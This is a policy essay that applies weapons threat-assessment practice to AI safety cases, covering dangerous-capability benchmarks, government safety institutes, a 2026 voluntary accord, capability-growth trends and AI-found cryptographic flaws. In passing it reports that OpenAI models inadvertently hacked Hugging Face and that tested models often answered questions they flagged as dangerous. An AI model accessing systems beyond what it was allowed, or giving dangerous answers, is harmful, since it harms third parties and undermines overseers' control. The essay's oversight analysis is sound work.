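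| Frontier Model Forum | Confidential exchange of jailbreaks and threat information | Sharing among six companies; resources for handling dual-use prompts | Outside validation; any duty to respond |
| MITRE ATLAS | Public catalog of attack techniques | Monthly updates; first rapid response report | Estimates of attackers' effort; forecasts |

DualChem shows how a government could commission part of a module. CAISSI developed it with Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models, and the best answered around 67 percent correctly. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so that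 developers can't train their models on them, which should make it possible to follow the trend by repeating the test on new models. The test measures a model's knowledge and which questions it will answer, but analysts would still have to estimate what a novice could do with the answers.

CAISSI is in a weak position to take on a larger role. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Two former officials said that the White House had recently become involved in its work and that CAISSI officials were informally reporting to an office there. Critics worry about political influence over its findings, while others think the connection could bring it more money and attention. A threat service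 doesn't have to publish everything, since VOLT reports are secret, but developers would have to receive the findings and trust that nobody had softened them.

A March presentation (NIST, 2026) listed supporting the secure deployment of US AI and protecting it from adversaries among the center's focus areas. A threat service would fit under either, but the list did not mention one. Stanciuc (2026) reports that in August the White House finalized a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. The test results could inform the service's module on cyberattacks, but developers can decline to take part.

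AISI is better placed to measure attackers' options. In October 2026, for example, it tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild specialist biological tools from published papers. This research bears directly on an assumption a developer might make, that novices can't get such tools because their makers restrict access. The same month, AISI reported that filtering dangerous material out of the training data of open-weight protein models worked but might not survive further training by a user. At present, each developer has to notice these studies and decide for itself whether they affect its safety case.

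The largest gap is therefore in applying general findings about attackers to a particular developer's claims. None of the four bodies is responsible for writing deployment reports, for a developer's critical parameters, or for issuing warnings early enough to allow for the three months that new safeguards might take. AISI or CAISI could probably begin that work with more staff and access to developers' safety cases. The power to make a company reopen a claim would have to come from a contract, a regulator or a law.

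## Where weapons practice does not carry over to AI

Because the Pentagon is the customer, it can make a manufacturer reopen a survivability claim. If officials doubt that an aircraft can survive, they can refuse to let it pass the next milestone, and the manufacturer will struggle to sell it to anyone else. An AI developer sells to the public. None of its customers can delay a release, and most have never seen its safety case.

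### Who can withhold approval

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes a description of it as "morally binding". The accord leaves room for later federal legislation. The companies promised technical controls on their models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

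These promises had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for the technical controls by the end of December. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

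An external auditor could eventually become the validator that an AI threat service would need. But each company will hire its own auditor, and a committee of the company's board will judge whether the company has complied. A weapon program office, by contrast, can't replace the Defense Intelligence Agency when it dislikes the agency's assessment of a missile.

The auditors also have a different subject: the model's own behavior, which is the first premise of a safety argument. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." An auditor could check those controls thoroughly without asking whether attackers now need four hours to defeat the safeguards instead of 40.

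The task force could easily ask every auditor to compare a developer's assumptions about attackers with a government assessment. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is the Director of National Intelligence, so the companies already deal with the official who oversees the US intelligence agencies. Under the present accord, though, a company that failed the comparison could still release its model.

One reply is that the Pentagon has less authority than it seems to. Its veto matters most before full production, and after that the Army can leave flat hulls on most of its Strykers without anyone stopping it. Developers also sometimes limit a release without being ordered to. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious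 as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Large customers could also write threat reviews into their contracts.

But a contract mainly protects the buyer, and the victims of a biological weapon may not be buyers. The gap in authority remains for models sold to the public, even with voluntary audits.

### When the danger comes from the maker

The accord's emphasis on models' own behavior is understandable. In July 2026, models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI later admitted that it could have reacted sooner. Weapons practice has no close parallel, since an armored truck may fail to protect its crew but doesn't create the threats it is built to withstand.

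Misbehavior of this kind mostly falls under the first premise, which a developer can check by testing its own system. Analysts who study criminals and foreign governments have no special skill at such testing, so a threat service could reasonably leave the problem to the developer's testers and auditors.

The weapons practice fits Hugging Face's situation less well. Its security rested on assumptions about who might attack and how capable they were, and the attacker turned out to be an AI from another company, OpenAI. The Defense Department's definition of a threat includes intention, but nobody at OpenAI intended this attack. A threat library for AI would therefore need modules on what other companies' models can do by accident, which the Defense Intelligence Agency has no reason to include in its own library.

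A developer can also create the next threat by choosing to release a better model. The set of attacks that adversaries can mount, A(t), grows when the developer gives them a more capable tool. The maker of the invented strike aircraft would be in a similar position if it also sold radars to the other side. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports an August 2026 warning from OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. OpenAI and Anthropic were also building some of the most capable models that attackers might use.

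The case for having outsiders describe the threat is weaker for AI. Production centers know more about foreign radars than program offices do, but an AI developer is often the first to know what its next model can do, and knows the most about it. The developer also has a commercial reason to play down how much the model will help attackers, and may have a reason to exaggerate it if it sells defensive tools.

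AI developers have an advantage over weapons analysts that may be the best answer to the difficulty of forecasting threats. American analysts cannot test against the radar that an enemy will field next year, but an AI developer has its next model before attackers do. The developer could use that model to attack the safeguards on its current products, and on competitors' products if they agreed, and give the results to the threat library before releasing the model. The forecast would then rest on a test of the actual future threat. It would not cover models from developers outside the arrangement, including foreign ones, so the library would still need analysts to watch those developers.

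### How quickly an assessment goes out of date

A new model can change the threat within months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report estimates by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, of how fast the models' time horizons are growing. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. METR puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, so over t months the time horizon grows by a factor of

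2^(t/3.6).

The table applies this to intervals from earlier in the comparison. Its last column shows the range if the true doubling time is 10 percent shorter or longer.

| Interval | What it corresponds to | Growth in time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | Refresh of a threat module | 102-fold | 67 to 170 |
| 9 months | The slowest of the old threat reports | 5.7-fold | 4.8 to 6.9 |
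| 3 months | The VOLT pilot for the JSTARS replacement | 1.8-fold | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| 1 month | An update to ATLAS | 1.2-fold | About 1.2 |

For the invented enemy radar, power times antenna area grew by 12 percent a year, or about 25 percent between the two-year refreshes of its module. AI time horizons, which double every 3.6 months, grow that much in about five weeks (3.6 × log₂ 1.25 ≈ 1.2 months). A threat service that copied the Pentagon's two-year refresh would be too slow to be useful for any premise that changes as models improve.

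These figures measure the abilities of models rather than those of attackers. A longer time horizon doesn't give anyone a laboratory, money or a motive, and a hundredfold increase in time horizon doesn't make a jailbreak a hundred times quicker to find. Attackers can also improve much faster than the trend, for example when somebody publishes a working jailbreak.

Researchers disagree about how much they can learn from the trend, even about models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Equal multiples of task length therefore don't always mark equal gains in ability. Outside the range from two to 30 minutes, however, Fithian finds that difficulty rises fairly steadily with the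 logarithm of the time humans need. Today's leading models have time horizons well past 30 minutes, so this correction may matter less for them.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do METR's tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is mostly good news for the refresh arithmetic, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias, which is that METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks.

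The more serious objection is that METR's trend may not hold for real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of the trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Attackers' work is messy too, so the biology trial that Hong and colleagues ran with novices may be a better guide to some threats than any software benchmark.

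In a November assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to three times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR thought AI's contribution to AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. If time horizons came to double every 1.8 months, they would more than triple in the three months analysts took to write a report.

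Part of the weapons model still applies because AI developers can also respond faster. The invented aircraft needed six years for its retrofit, and in that time the enemy radar's power times antenna area grew 1.97-fold (1.12⁶). The invented AI company needs three months to build new safeguards, and AI time horizons grow 1.8-fold in those months. Both response times are made up, but the examples show that a defense can keep up with a fast threat if it is also fast. Forecasts and breach notices can still work when everyone involved works on a timescale of weeks.

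The people who write and check assessments may not be able to keep up. Production centers were short of staff even when assessments were refreshed only every two years, and a careful outside review of one AI safety case took about four person-months. AI could do some of the analysts' work, although a validator would have to be careful about relying on a model from the developer it was checking.

The ten-year rule carries over least well. METR's trend, extended for ten years, gives growth of about ten billionfold, which is a reason to distrust the extrapolation rather than design around it. A developer's response time is a better guide to how far ahead it should look.

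### Changing or withdrawing a released model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw every copy at once. With a tested fix ready, it could give every user the safer version the same day. An army cannot change all its vehicles at once, and even the urgent new hull for the Stryker took more than a year to reach soldiers. In this respect, the weapons practice should work better for hosted AI than it does for weapons.

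With open-weight models, by contrast, the developer can't withdraw or retrofit copies that people have already downloaded, and it usually can't find out who has them. It also can't block an account, so the invented company's safety case, which relies on blocking attackers in time, would fail on the day the company published the weights. The developer would learn from a later breach notice that its claim had become false, but it would have no way to make the claim true again.

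Others could still use the notice. Companies that sell custom DNA might screen their orders more strictly, and hospitals might fix the software that a model had learned to attack. These measures resemble the change in tactics that protects a crew without changing its truck. But they put the burden of the developer's decision on people who had no part in it.

The best response is to hold the review before release. A developer could offer a model through its own servers for some months, watch how attackers use it, and publish the weights only if the safety case's premises still held. Tests of today's closed models also give some idea of what anyone will soon be able to run at home, since AISI has found that open-weight models are only months behind closed ones at cyber tasks.

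A defender of open weights could add that the forecast doesn't have to cover the model's whole existence, because once stronger models are freely available, attackers have little reason to prefer the old one and it adds less to the danger. That argument is sound for a single release, but if every developer relied on it, the baseline of what attackers can do would keep rising.

### Secret findings and the people who must act on them

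Weapons programs keep their threat reports secret, but engineers who must design against a threat can normally get clearance to read about it. Clearance is much harder to arrange when the people who must respond are the operators of most of the world's computer networks.

Encryption protects data as long as no one knows how to solve certain mathematical problems in a reasonable time. This external premise failed for some widely used cryptography in late 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses "have always existed", according to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5. The premise failed because some people had learned more about the encryption and the mathematics, though neither had changed.

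The two companies say they promptly told the US government what they had found and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". The public first heard on December 2, in two notices that seemed to conflict. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), wrote that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, and that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the same discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both statements may be true, since a flaw can be serious without being easy to exploit today, but a network owner had no way to check.

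After a briefing from the US government, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The agency saw no immediate threat. Its confirmation is better evidence than the companies' word alone, because the agency has the expertise to judge such a claim and doesn't sell AI models. But it is part of an allied government and relied at least partly on what Washington told it.

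Officials asked network owners to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The US standards for it use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. The NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to speed up immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027, and critical systems will finish earlier.

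Network owners therefore received a breach notice and a recommended response, but no threat module. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and exact discovery dates, so outsiders couldn't tell how much an attack would cost or how long the government had known. The Rupture Brief notes that the companies' statement leaves open whether the weaknesses affect elliptic-curve mathematics, which Bitcoin's transaction signatures depend on.

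The missing details make the response less efficient. Suppose an organization has 100 systems, 40 of which use the weakened algorithm, and can convert ten a month. If it knew which algorithm was affected, it could protect all 40 in four months. If it worked in random order, it would on average have converted only 16 of the 40 by then, and would probably not reach the last one until the tenth month. The aircraft programs that received radar signatures in order of convenience had the same problem.

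Withholding the method is easy to defend because publishing it could help attackers before most defenders had switched. But the companies do sometimes publish their methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in production, so other cryptographers could examine the work without putting anyone's data at risk.

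Keeping the algorithms' names secret is harder to assess. Publishing the names might help skilled attackers find the flaw, but it would also let defenders start with the affected systems. Governments could give the names in confidence to the companies that maintain browsers, operating systems and payment networks, whose updates reach everyone else. Weapons programs similarly share secrets with contractors who need them. Sharing the names this way would leave out small organizations that run their own systems, and every additional recipient would make a leak more likely.

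Outside reviewers can at least disclose what they have to leave out. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still couldn't check the findings, but they knew which ones they had to take on trust. A validator of secret threat modules could publish the same kind of account.

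A threat service could also set an end date for the secrecy. The joint statement concedes that American labs are not the only ones doing research, so others may find the same weaknesses. Once an adversary knows about them, withholding the details mainly hinders defenders. The service would therefore need to review the decision to withhold details at least as often as it reviewed the threat.
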